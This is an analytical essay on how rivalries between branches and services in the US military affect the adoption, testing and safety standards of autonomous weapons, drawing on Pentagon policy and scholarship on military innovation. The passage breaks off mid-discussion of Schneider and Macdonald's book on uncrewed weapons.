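# How rivalries inside armed services shape the adoption and safety standards of autonomous weapons

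## Services, branches and autonomous weapons

An armed service is a separately organised part of a country's military, such as an army, a navy or an air force. Each service contains branches, which are professional groups such as infantry, submarines or fighter aviation, with their own training, careers and equipment. The branches of a service compete for the same budget and the same limited number of senior posts. This competition affects which weapons the service buys and how carefully it tests them. Autonomous weapons intensify the competition because a machine that finds and attacks targets by itself may take over work that an existing branch considers its own.

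### How a service is put together

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, contains the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force. These services recruit, train and equip people. Combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function, direct forces from several services in combat. A combatant commander may want a weapon but depend on a service to buy it and train people to use it.

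Army branches include infantry, armour (tanks), field artillery and aviation. Most of the Navy's combat officers serve in surface ships, submarines or aircraft. An officer usually enters a branch young and stays in it for most of a career, attending its schools and commanding progressively larger units. Boards of more senior officers from the same service read candidates' records and recommend whom to promote; the president nominates generals and admirals, and the Senate confirms them. Board members can judge a record from their own branch more easily than that of a candidate who has spent ten years with an unfamiliar kind of machine.

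Each service's headquarters also drafts a multi-year spending plan, which the defense secretary's staff revises before Congress appropriates the money. The services and their branch schools write most doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, makes the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments responsible for doctrine, training and testing.

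A mission justifies a budget, the budget pays for units, and the units supply the commands that officers need for promotion. A branch that loses a mission may therefore produce fewer generals. Individual programs also compete for money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that defense officials have an incentive to commit money quickly so that it is not "lost" to another program.

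Intraservice rivalry is competition within a single armed service, as in the US Air Force of the 1950s. Bomber generals ran Strategic Air Command, which held the main nuclear mission and with it the largest share of the service's money. Fighter officers in Tactical Air Command wanted a nuclear role of their own, and the Air Force bought fighters designed to carry atomic bombs, including the F-105. This budget contest partly shaped the design of the F-105, which American pilots later flew over North Vietnam with conventional bombs.

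Whole services compete in the same way, and battlefield software may be a current example. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, which handles intelligence and targeting, a program of record, meaning one with an approved requirement and its own line in the long-term budget. It was to be the core of a network joining every service's sensors and weapons. Yet Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *Defining Autonomy* that the Navy has its own Project Overmatch, the Air Force its Advanced Battle Management System and the Army its Next Generation Command and Control. They call this fragmentation, not rivalry, but they also write of "how badly each service wants its own thing". Part of the fragmentation may have good technical reasons, since a submarine and a tank battalion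 need different things from a network.

The services control careers, which explains why a Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 about a planned Autonomous Warfare Command addressed career fields for robotics. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials had until 4 December to instruct the services on these fields. Officials also planned to consult Congress about giving the command "service-like authorities". A headquarters can request robots without such career fields or authorities, but it would struggle to offer their operators a career.

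### What counts as autonomous

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which can fire without permission but which a human operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

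The directive does not define a remotely piloted weapon. Its nearest term is "remotely operated platform", a craft "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". That term describes where the operator is, while "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" describe whether a person or the weapon picks the target. A remotely piloted drone could therefore carry an autonomous missile.

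A piloted drone such as the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely operated platform. A crew on the ground flies it, watches through its cameras and chooses what to hit. As long as the crew picks every target, the drone is at the manual end of the scale.

A homing missile, even the "fire and forget" kind that finds its target only after launch, is semi-autonomous only if the people firing it follow certain procedures. Those procedures must make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator selected. If they fire the same missile into an area where nobody has identified any targets, the case for calling it semi-autonomous no longer holds, even though the hardware is unchanged.

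Many warships carry an automatic air defence such as the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself while the crew watches. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Other autonomous weapons need an extra approval from top Pentagon officials, called senior review. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people.

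The fourth system is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy could detect and destroy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, since it selects which radar to attack after a person decides where to send it. An American weapon that worked this way would need the senior review.

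### Why the borders are disputed

Much of the trouble comes from machines that can do more than their users allow. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike, so the drone is semi-autonomous in practice. Outsiders cannot easily check such a claim, and a policy change could make it untrue without visibly changing the drone. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer rejects that description.

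Even specialists can disagree about how autonomous a particular weapon is. Just Security reports that Russia's V2U drone can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. That stricter standard requires a machine to take a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack.

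The phrase "specific target group" raises a different problem. Its official definition is firmer than critics sometimes allow, since it covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a general class such as "tanks of this model". Suppose, however, that a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Just Security raises the question of whether the drones may hunt them down one by one, which the definition does not settle. A strict reading would rule this out because the formation the operator selected no longer exists, while a looser reading would allow it because the tanks are the same.

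There is also disagreement about what counts as part of an autonomous weapon. CSIS proposes that the category cover software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones, since the software may make the decision to strike. The proposal follows the logic of the existing definition, which is based on the human role rather than the physical object. But it would also bring a great deal of command and intelligence software under rules written for munitions, and someone would have to decide how early in the process leading to a strike those rules should apply.

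The common terms for human control do little to settle which weapons count as autonomous. Writers describe a human as "in the loop" (approving targets), "on the loop" (able to intervene) or "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates autonomous weapons with "out of the loop" systems and contrasts them with supervised ones, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The Phalanx is therefore autonomous under the directive but not under the primer. International forums have no agreed definition.

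A service that wants to field a weapon quickly has a motive to call it semi-autonomous, because that label exempts it from the senior review. Contractors, as Just Security notes, also describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The definitions may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of June 2026. In mid-August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, its public list of directives, still showed the January 2023 text.

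### From requirement to fielding

Suppose infantry officers in the US Army want a small armed drone that can circle behind a hill and attack armoured vehicles it finds there, with no radio link for an enemy to jam.

They first need a requirement, the official statement of what the new system must be able to do. It "tells the rest of the system what to buy, build, or develop", according to Inside Government Contracts (2025), a law-firm blog. Helicopter pilots and artillery officers, who also destroy armoured vehicles, can object that the drone duplicates what they have, or press for features that turn it into something else. The Army's leaders can refuse the requirement outright. Until recently the proposal might then have gone through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Feinberg ended most of that in 2025,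 returning control of requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The one remaining outside veto belongs to a board led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which can, by exception, single out a service's requirement for change or termination under the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

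The drone also needs funding. The Army's budget staff can leave it out of the spending plan or give it too little to survive, and the deputy secretary can cut it when the services' plans are combined. Congress can then change the resulting request as it likes. For fiscal year 2026, it gave the Virginia-class submarine more than the Pentagon had requested and the E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a radar aircraft, less, according to a Congressional Research Service report on weapons funding (2026). An officer whose program loses inside the Army may therefore find allies on a congressional committee, as may an officer who wants the program cancelled.

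Development turns the requirement into a working machine. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) lists four routes for weapons: urgent capability, middle tier, major capability and software. A major program passes decision points called Milestones A, B and C, and formal development starts at B. GAO put the expected time to a first usable capability at more than 12 years. A small drone would probably take a faster route. On any route, the "portfolio acquisition executive" in charge can slow or redirect the project. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these officials authority to direct programs, move money and adjust a system's features. Because this drone picks its own targets, three senior Pentagon officials must also approve it before formal development starts, and any of them can withhold approval.

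Engineers test the drone against its specifications, and then ordinary soldiers try it under realistic conditions in what is called operational testing. The Army runs most of this testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office independent of the services, approves the test plans for the largest programs and any others it chooses to oversee. Poor results give the acquisition executive, the senior reviewers or Congress a reason to cancel a weapon, but cancellation is not automatic.

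Meanwhile, the Army secretary must ensure that lawyers review whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. For a drone under senior review, lawyers give a preliminary opinion before formal development and a complete one before fielding, both in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel. The senior reviewers must confirm that the legal review is complete before they approve the drone.

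Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations. The Department of Defense applies the term even to prototypes, so a drone labeled an experiment still needs approval before it is used in combat. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this senior review in an urgent case. Once the drone is fielded, a combatant commander can still decline to use it, and may not use it outside the terms of its approval.

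Army officials, including the infantry's rivals, control or share control of nearly every step in this sequence. Outsiders can veto weapons that the Army sends forward, but they never see the drones that Army staff reject earlier.

### Three kinds of safety standard

People who call an autonomous weapon safe may mean different things. Engineers often mean reliability, which the White House defines as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Testers can measure it by counting crashes, duds and missed targets. The result depends on what the weapon was required to do and on the trial conditions.

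A second standard concerns harm to the wrong people, whether a force's own troops or civilians. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent "friendly fire incidents against U.S. servicemembers", and warned that an accident could also lose the United States its access to foreign bases and airspace. The existing directive covers this under unintended engagements, which include unacceptable harm to bystanders. It requires reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so somebody must decide what is acceptable. Protecting troops can also conflict with protecting civilians, since a quick-firing defensive weapon may save the soldiers at a checkpoint but endanger a family driving towards it.

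Human control over the use of force is also a separate matter. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. Human control over the use of force also differs somewhat from what the White House calls controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, because a person could have a reliable off switch but no say in the choice of target.

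The infantry's drone could do well on one of these standards and badly on another. It might strike every armoured vehicle in its search area, as the requirement demands, including a friendly one that had strayed into it. The Army could require a soldier to approve each shot, which would add human control and might save the friendly crew. But the drone would then need a radio link again, and if an enemy jammed the link, the drone would circle until its battery ran out.

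## Theories of how militaries change in peacetime

In peacetime, a military service lacks the quick evidence that combat gives about which weapons work. It relies on exercises, war games and argument, and most of the officers who judge the results belong to a branch that could lose out from change. Political scientists have studied for four decades why services sometimes change how they fight anyway, and they disagree about how much rivalry between branches affects this.

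Scholars of military change usually write about "innovation". Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), reserves the term for cases in which a fighting branch adopts a new way of operating or a new fighting branch appears. Doing an accepted job better counts as reform. By this definition, an infantry company that replaces its mortars with loitering munitions but otherwise operates as before has reformed, while an army that built brigades around weapons that find and attack targets on their own would have innovated.

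Adam Grissom classified theories of military innovation in a 2006 survey, and scholars still use his classification. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, summarises its four schools, which place the decisive struggle between civilians and the military, between services, between the branches of one service, or within a military's culture. Only the school that studies branches treats intraservice rivalry as the main cause of change. Explaining the fate of autonomous weapons by branch rivalry therefore means taking a side in an unsettled dispute.

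Grissom also complained that all four schools look for change at the top. One of his examples was the German 88-millimetre gun, which was designed to shoot down aircraft. German crews used it against tanks in the Spanish Civil War, and troops still did so after an army review in 1937 dismissed it for that role. Ukraine's small attack drones had a similar start. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted them as too crude, but demand from the front overrode those doubts. In both cases, however, the users were in combat, which gave their demands an authority that few users in a peacetime service have.

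### Civilian pressure

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) founded the civil-military school. Posen argues that when a rival state becomes more threatening, civilian leaders who normally leave the generals alone start to ask what their forces would do in a war. They find a service attached to its routines and want to change it, but lack the professional knowledge to design the change. They therefore turn to "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas and little support in their own service. The civilians protect these officers and impose the new doctrine.

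Posen tested the idea on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. In the best-known case, the Royal Air Force's leaders preferred bombers, but ministers alarmed by German rearmament pushed them towards the fighter defences that won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

Rosen disputes this case. He argues that the air force had already built a network for warning, communication and control, and that radar, once it worked, fitted in easily. On this reading, the ministers of 1937 sped up a change already under way. More broadly, he argues that civilian influence does not last, because civilians leave office and the officers who did what they wanted then face a promotion board. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for counterinsurgency, or war against guerrillas. The Army complied on paper, but advising foreign troops did little for an officer's career, and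 Rosen counts the episode as a failed innovation.

### Senior officers and promotion

In Rosen's own explanation, change starts inside the service, when respected senior officers notice a lasting shift in the conditions of war, such as a new technology or a new region where they may have to fight. They work out what he calls a theory of victory, an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They translate the theory into critical tasks that units can practise. Then they open a promotion pathway, a sequence of posts through which officers who specialise in those tasks can reach senior rank.

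Peacetime change depends mostly on whether officers who specialize in a new technology can rise to senior rank. A lieutenant who sees that drone officers never rise above lieutenant colonel will pick another specialty, however good the drones are. Twenty years later the service has no generals who understand drones or want to spend money on them.

Rosen's main case is American naval aviation. After the First World War, the US Navy's pilots were frustrated by limited careers and a shortage of commands, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Battleship officers dominated the Navy. In July 1921 Congress created a Bureau of Aeronautics, and Rear Admiral William Moffett became its first chief.

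Moffett was an insider. He had graduated from the Naval Academy in 1890, held the Medal of Honor and commanded a battleship, according to the naval museum Patriots Point. While he was captain of the *Mississippi*, aviators experimented with flying wheeled aircraft from a makeshift wooden deck on one of the ship's gun turrets. He was not a pilot, but he qualified as an aviation observer in 1922, which the U.S. Naval Institute attributes to a demand from Congress.

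His bureau had unusual powers. According to Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011), in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, it wrote the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the aviation budget, ran a factory and controlled the training and "to some degree the promotion" of naval aviators. An infantry officer who wants an armed drone today has to go through a different office for nearly every one of these functions.

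Naval officers developed the theory of victory largely through war games. At the Naval War College, they played out battles with more carriers than the Navy owned, and their hypotheses often shaped the fleet's large annual exercises. Captain Joseph Reeves, who commanded the battle fleet's aircraft, turned the ideas into drills at sea.

The pathway followed in 1926, when an act of 24 June, which HistoryCentral reproduces in a naval chronology, reserved the command of aircraft carriers for qualified aviators or aviation observers, and the command of air stations, flying schools and tactical flight units for aviators alone. A battleship captain without aviation qualifications could no longer move on to command a carrier. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* quotes a historian as saying that any senior officer who wanted a carrier had to be a pilot, but the law also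 allowed observers.

When war began in Europe in 1939, the US Navy had five first-line carriers. By the end of the war it had added 17 large ones and dozens of smaller ones. Money and shipyards explain how the Navy got the ships, while officers' careers help explain why it also had commanders and procedures ready for them.

### What else the carrier story could show

But almost every other school can claim the same case as evidence. Congress wrote the rule on carrier commands on the advice of a presidential board, so civilians shaped promotions in this case, which Rosen says they can rarely do. Russell (2020), in *Twenty-First-Century Innovation Pathways for the U.S. Navy*, places carriers in a cycle of action and reaction among rival navies, which makes foreign threat the main cause of change.

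The case also involves rivalry between services. Billy Mitchell, an Army airman, was campaigning for an independent air force, and civilian supporters of aviation were urging Congress to create a department of aeronautics. The Navy could have lost all its aircraft, which gave battleship officers a reason to treat their own aviators well. Hone and colleagues call Moffett's bureau "the key obstacle" to merging all military aviation into one department. The subtitle of a thesis, *The Paradoxical Paradigm* (1997), even credits Mitchell with preventing the separate air force he wanted. Rosen likewise thinks that outsiders like Mitchell tend to harden resistance.

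Britain's Royal Navy also had carriers and enthusiasts for them, but Rosen classes its interwar carrier aviation as a failure because aviators had no lasting path to senior rank. That career problem arose from a settlement between the services, under which the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the period. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of career paths from the effect of the settlement.

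Hone and colleagues show that after 1945 the Royal Navy was first to develop the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid, the three devices that let carriers operate jets. The US Navy copied them and, with far more money, used them on a larger scale. A service evidently can have good ideas without a strong promotion pathway, so Rosen's claim is most defensible as a claim about what happens to ideas afterwards.

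### Competition between services

Owen Coté's *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (1996) tests the interservice explanation against the civil-military and intraservice ones by comparing two missiles that the US Navy put on submarines.

In the 1950s, national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear weapons. The Navy developed an alternative, Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines that were very hard to find. The Air Force responded to this competition by making its own weapons better able to survive an attack. Later the Navy developed Trident II, which was again superior to what the Air Force had. By then the two services were cooperating, and the Navy treated the missile as a complement to land-based forces. Those forces became no safer, and nuclear doctrine did not change.

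Coté concludes that relations between the services explain this difference better than relations between branches or between soldiers and civilians. He finds the link weaker for Trident than for Polaris, and two missiles are a small sample, but he directly challenges anyone who puts branches at the centre. He adds that civilian leaders can deliberately stir up competition, so the civilians in Posen's theory could get results without mavericks.

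Harvey Sapolsky, who supervised Coté's thesis at MIT, makes the broader case for rivalry. According to *Let 'Em Fight*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his 1996 article, the Army and Air Force may tell civilians about weaknesses that the Navy would rather hide, and a defense secretary who faces divided generals can find allies among them. The fear of losing a mission also makes services think harder, as with Polaris. In *Turf battles*, a 2008 letter to a magazine, Sapolsky still held that rivalry solves most of the important defense problems that people usually blame on it.

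This kind of competition requires that the services have something to gain. According to CSIS's *Bad Idea*, their shares of the budget have been fairly stable since the 1960s, and they have learned to keep their quarrels quiet. If an Army drone unit found a cheaper way to sink ships, the Army might get little of the Navy's money for it, so Army leaders would have little reason to promote the idea.

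There are also good reasons to doubt that the fights produce the right weapon. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (2026) gives the example of a target that either artillery or a cruise missile could destroy. The Army would probably argue for artillery, and for the infantry that goes with it, even if the missile cost less. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says the Cold War contests wasted time and money and created new dangers to the command and control of forces. Sapolsky could accept all this and still say that civilians learn more from biased advocates than from silent ones. That seems right when civilians have the time and staff to check what they hear, but much less so when they are in a hurry.

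### Culture and the capacity to adopt

The cultural school doubts that interests alone explain how militaries change, since people have to decide what their interests are. Elizabeth Kier's example is the French army between the world wars. In 1928 French politicians cut conscription to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could only fight a slow, tightly scripted and defensive battle, and the army built its doctrine on that belief. Officers with other assumptions about conscripts could have chosen a different doctrine under the same one-year term.

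According to Griffin, Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff describe three ways such beliefs change. Senior leaders can deliberately reshape the culture, an outside shock can discredit it, or a military can copy another military it admires. Griffin adds that scholars who take culture seriously have largely dominated the field since then.

Once a service has decided on a drone, a researcher can always attribute a rejection to a hostile culture or a purchase to a change in culture. The explanation is convincing only when the researcher documents the beliefs before the decision. *Evolving towards military innovation* comes closer to this because it reports interviews with 17 serving Australian Army officers and one civil servant about a future change, the use of AI in command. Their views of automation drew on shared experience with earlier digital systems, and branch interest alone did not account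 for them. The article predicts that consensus will form gradually, without the internal struggle that Rosen describes. That may be true of headquarters software, which leaves the branches in place, but it is less obvious for a machine that replaces a tank crew.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory, which separates the financial cost of an innovation from the organisational disruption it requires. He argues that rich states adopt expensive innovations that fit their existing organisation, while cheap but disruptive ones suit newer organisations with fewer habits to break. One of his examples is suicide bombing, which costs little but which long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt.

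Small autonomous weapons look cheap and disruptive. According to Steckler, a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells AI guidance modules for about $300 a drone. But using autonomous drones to full effect would mean redesigning doctrine, units, training and supply. An uncrewed warship is expensive as well as disruptive. Branch rivalry fits into this theory as part of the disruption, since every redesigned unit takes posts away from someone.

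### When would robotics get its first admiral?

Rosen's account implies a timetable for change. Suppose a US service commissions its first officers in a new robotics specialty in 2027, under the career fields that the Pentagon began planning in late 2026. If an officer needs about 25 years to reach flag rank (general or admiral), the first to have spent a whole career in robotics would do so around 2052.

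The early history of naval aviation suggests this is not pessimistic. Moffett became an admiral 31 years after leaving the Naval Academy. John Towers, one of the Navy's first pilots, left the Academy in 1906, learned to fly in 1911 and became a rear admiral in 1939.

A new specialty is also small, and most officers never reach flag rank. Say that 40 people enter robotics each year and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting there. These figures are only for illustration. The chance that a given year's class produces at least one general or admiral is

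1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33.

On average, the service would wait until 2054, for its third class, the class of 2029. Doubling the intake to 80 raises the chance for each class to about 55 per cent, which shortens the average wait to the second class. A 1986 law that CSIS describes also requires officers to serve in a post outside their own service before promotion to flag rank, which leaves them less time to command robotic units.

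Lateral transfers, officers who move in from other branches, could reach flag rank much sooner. An officer who transfers in 2027 after *s* years of service could do so in about 2052 − *s*, which is 2042 for a major with 10 years of service and 2032 for a colonel with 20. A service could also put an experienced senior officer in charge at once, as the Navy did in 1921 with Moffett, who was then a captain. His successor at the bureau, Ernest King, had earned his pilot's wings only in 1927, 26 years after leaving the Academy.

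A service can therefore have senior robotics officers before the 2050s by transferring them from other branches, but it cannot quickly get senior officers who have spent their careers working with robots. A transferred helicopter pilot has credibility with promotion boards but may also believe that drones exist to support helicopters. The Navy's transfers worked partly because the 1926 law protected commands for the younger pilots rising behind the transferred officers. Without such protection, older branches could use a robotics specialty to place colonels they have no room for.

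Some signs of change would appear before the first admiral. *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation*, a thesis on the US Navy, suggests looking for old combat arms shrinking or disappearing and for the best junior officers staking their future on a new career path. Promotion to major comes perhaps ten years into a career, so promotion lists for that rank would start to show around 2037 whether robotics officers have such a path.

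### Telling the explanations apart

All of these theories can explain slow adoption, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. Adoption may instead be slow simply because the machines do not work well enough, or because no enemy is dangerous enough to make it urgent.

| Explanation | What it predicts about autonomous weapons | What would tell it from its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure (Posen) | Services adopt them after a threat alarms civilian leaders, who back dissenting officers | Adoption follows civilian orders and outlasts those civilians, even with promotion rules unchanged |
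| Senior sponsors and careers (Rosen) | Adoption lasts only where specialists can reach senior rank | Services with similar money and threats diverge after one of them changes its promotion rules |
| Competition between services (Coté, Sapolsky) | A service moves fastest where another could take the mission | Programs speed up when a second service enters and slow down when the two agree to share |
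| Culture (Kier, Farrell) | Services accept machines that fit their beliefs about fighting and reshape or refuse the rest | Services with the same incentives choose differently, in line with beliefs on record beforehand |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Cheap additions to existing units spread quickly, and systems that need new units spread slowly | The amount of reorganisation predicts delay better than branch losses or threat do |
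| Immature technology | Adoption tracks performance in realistic trials | Once the machines pass, branches that stand to lose work adopt them as readily as the others |
| Low threat | Adoption waits for a dangerous enemy | All branches speed up together when the danger grows, without new careers or civilian orders |

The argument that immature technology is holding back full autonomy is stronger than people who write about military bureaucracy tend to admit. Russia and Ukraine have strong incentives to use whatever works, but Steckler finds that most of their drones still depend heavily on a human pilot. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. If rivalry between branches were the main obstacle to full autonomy, both armies should be much further along.

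Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. A peacetime branch that rejects this kind of partial autonomy therefore cannot justify its decision by calling the technology immature. Poor performance does not always end a program either. The US Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones from 2014 until 2025, although some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed because they had better options. The Army would have dropped the Shadow sooner if it had judged the drone on performance. Steckler blames the delay on a culture that treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots and rewarded officers for reporting success.

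Russell's naval history supports the low-threat explanation. After 1991 the US Navy had no serious rival at sea, and its plans for a new fleet went badly. It cut back or stopped two new classes of warship and struggled with delays and rising costs on a new carrier. Russell blames a drift in strategy as well as the costs. But these failures came during a period of lavish spending and eager experiment, so low threat explains a lack of direction better than a lack of effort.

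*Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) comes close to testing the theories in the table against each other. Grant, an Air Force officer, traced ten drone programs in the Air Force and Navy. The services adopted a drone when it solved a recognised military problem and funding continued. Beliefs and identity strengthened or weakened this tendency, and no single theory explained the whole pattern. Grant also observes that the services did not add the most capable drones to their inventories, even though the technology was mature, resources were ample and there was an operational need.

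Grant's finding is probably the most damaging evidence against a pure rivalry theory. But branches help write the requirements that establish a "recognised military problem", and they compete over the budgets that supply "consistent money". The finding may therefore describe how rivalry works as much as it refutes the theory. Testing this would require cases in which everyone recognised the problem, money was available, and the only difference was whose jobs the drone threatened. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald instead approach the question through the preferences of the people in the branches.

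### When innovation does harm

Most of this literature treats change as good. Grissom noticed that scholars counted a change as innovation only if it made a force more effective. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the US military and reported finding none. Kendrick Kuo, of the US Naval War College, thinks such cases exist and that the field has mostly failed to look for them.

Kuo argues that the danger arises when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its leaders bet on a new capability to close the gap, and they pay for it by cutting older ones before they have good evidence that the new one works. The service then discovers in war that the new capability falls short and that it still needed the old ones.

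His main case, retold in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, is the British army between the world wars. The British were radical about armour. They set up an experimental mechanised force early and later built armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks, which they expected to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The German army also innovated, but it kept tanks, infantry and guns working together. When the two met in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British brigades did badly, and the army had to relearn older methods. The armies differed in other ways too, so doctrine does not fully explain the result. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that the side more willing to adopt new ideas will win.

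Kuo's argument implies that a branch resisting autonomous weapons may be right even when it is protecting its own interests. Suppose an army disbands half its artillery to pay for drone swarms, and the enemy then learns to fool the drones with decoys. Artillery officers who had objected to protect their careers would also have been right. Posen warned in 1984 that neither innovation nor stability deserves to be "valued a priori". In peacetime, observers often cannot tell whether an objection is obstructive or prudent, because the evidence would have to come from a war.

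Even Kuo is concerned with whether a force wins. None of these theories tries to explain how safe a weapon has to be, who tests it or how much control a human keeps, and they give mixed answers when extended to these questions. Sapolsky's reasoning suggests that a rival service would publicise a drone's friendly-fire accidents. Rosen's could point either way. The founders of a young robotics branch would have reason to test their machines hard, because they need other officers to trust them, but also to keep quiet about failures, because they need early successes.

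## How careers and identity decide which systems a branch accepts

Most of the officers who draft requirements, rank them for funding and choose who will operate a new weapon belong to established branches. They tend to ask whether the weapon will help with their branch's work or take it over.

Officers care most about the work that earns them status and promotion. For fighter pilots, that work is flying fighters and later commanding fighter units. A drone that carries extra missiles for a fighter pilot makes the pilot more effective, but one that shoots down enemy aircraft with no pilot nearby could make the pilot's job unnecessary.

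If a machine supports the work a branch prizes, the branch usually embraces it. If the machine could replace that work, officers may reshape it into an assistant, for instance by insisting that a pilot in a crewed aircraft direct it. If they cannot, they may starve it of support. They rarely need to refuse it openly, because they can leave it near the bottom of a funding list or staff its program with people whom promotion boards overlook.

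Scharre (2014) observed in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* that the US military had welcomed robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal but not for air-to-air combat. A bomb technician loses no standing when a robot approaches the bomb instead. The Army also prohibited evacuating casualties in uncrewed vehicles, which is harder to attribute to self-interest, because a commander might not want to leave a wounded soldier in a vehicle with nobody aboard to help.

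Schneider argues in *Investing in Emerging Technologies* that a branch's support, resistance or apathy is most likely to affect what happens to an uncrewed system when the branch has no serious competition within its service. Where several branches compete, a system that one branch rejects has a better chance of finding a sponsor in another.

### What each service thinks it is for

Much thinking about service identity goes back to Carl Builder's *The Masks of War* (1989). Builder argued that each American service has a lasting personality that affects how its members see technology. In Schneider's summary, the Navy prizes tradition and independent command at sea. The Air Force is younger and insecure about its independence, and "the love of flying machines and flight" holds its members together. The Army thinks of itself in terms of people and tends to adopt technology late.

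Builder also described identities within services, such as those of bomber and fighter pilots. The Navy has the clearest divisions, because surface officers, submariners and aircrew have separate personnel systems.

Schneider uses these identities to explain some odd episodes in weapons history. Early torpedoes worked well enough to threaten a navy built around big ships with big guns, and officers of those ships resisted them. In the 1970s the Air Force opposed cruise missiles because it feared they would weaken the case for its new bomber, the B-1. It also nearly cut GPS satellites several times because some officers preferred bombs that a pilot guides with a laser.

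The Navy's ballistic missiles show how a sponsor can change whether a service accepts a weapon. Schneider says the Navy embraced them once Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of nuclear submarines, saw that they would make submarines more important. Coté attributes the Navy's decision to competition with the Air Force. Both could be right, since the Navy wanted a nuclear missile to compete with the Air Force, and its submarine force had reason to adopt one.

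### *The Hand Behind Unmanned*

Schneider and Julia Macdonald developed the argument in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), a history of American uncrewed weapons from mines and torpedoes to drones. They wanted to know why the United States had spent so much of its money on large, remotely piloted aircraft, and why most of these belonged to the Air Force, even though one would expect its pilots to object.

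Their method is process tracing, according to New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*. This means following a decision step by step to see which causes were at work at each point. They used Pentagon documents and interviews with participants, including former defense secretary William Perry and former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a review for the Australian Army's research centre, Rhodes counts the depth of this research among the book's main strengths.

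According to the Hoover Institution's transcript of the book's launch in March 2025, Schneider called service identity "the number one reason why we buy some technologies over others". But an identity formed around ships or fighters does not always help officers decide what to do with a new technology. Schneider and Macdonald think officers relied on two other beliefs in those cases.

One belief is that technology occasionally brings a military revolution, making forces far more effective, and that the country that adopts it first wins. Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon think tank called the Office of Net Assessment, spread this idea for decades. He had little money to spend on weapons, so he cultivated scholars and young officers who later reached senior posts.

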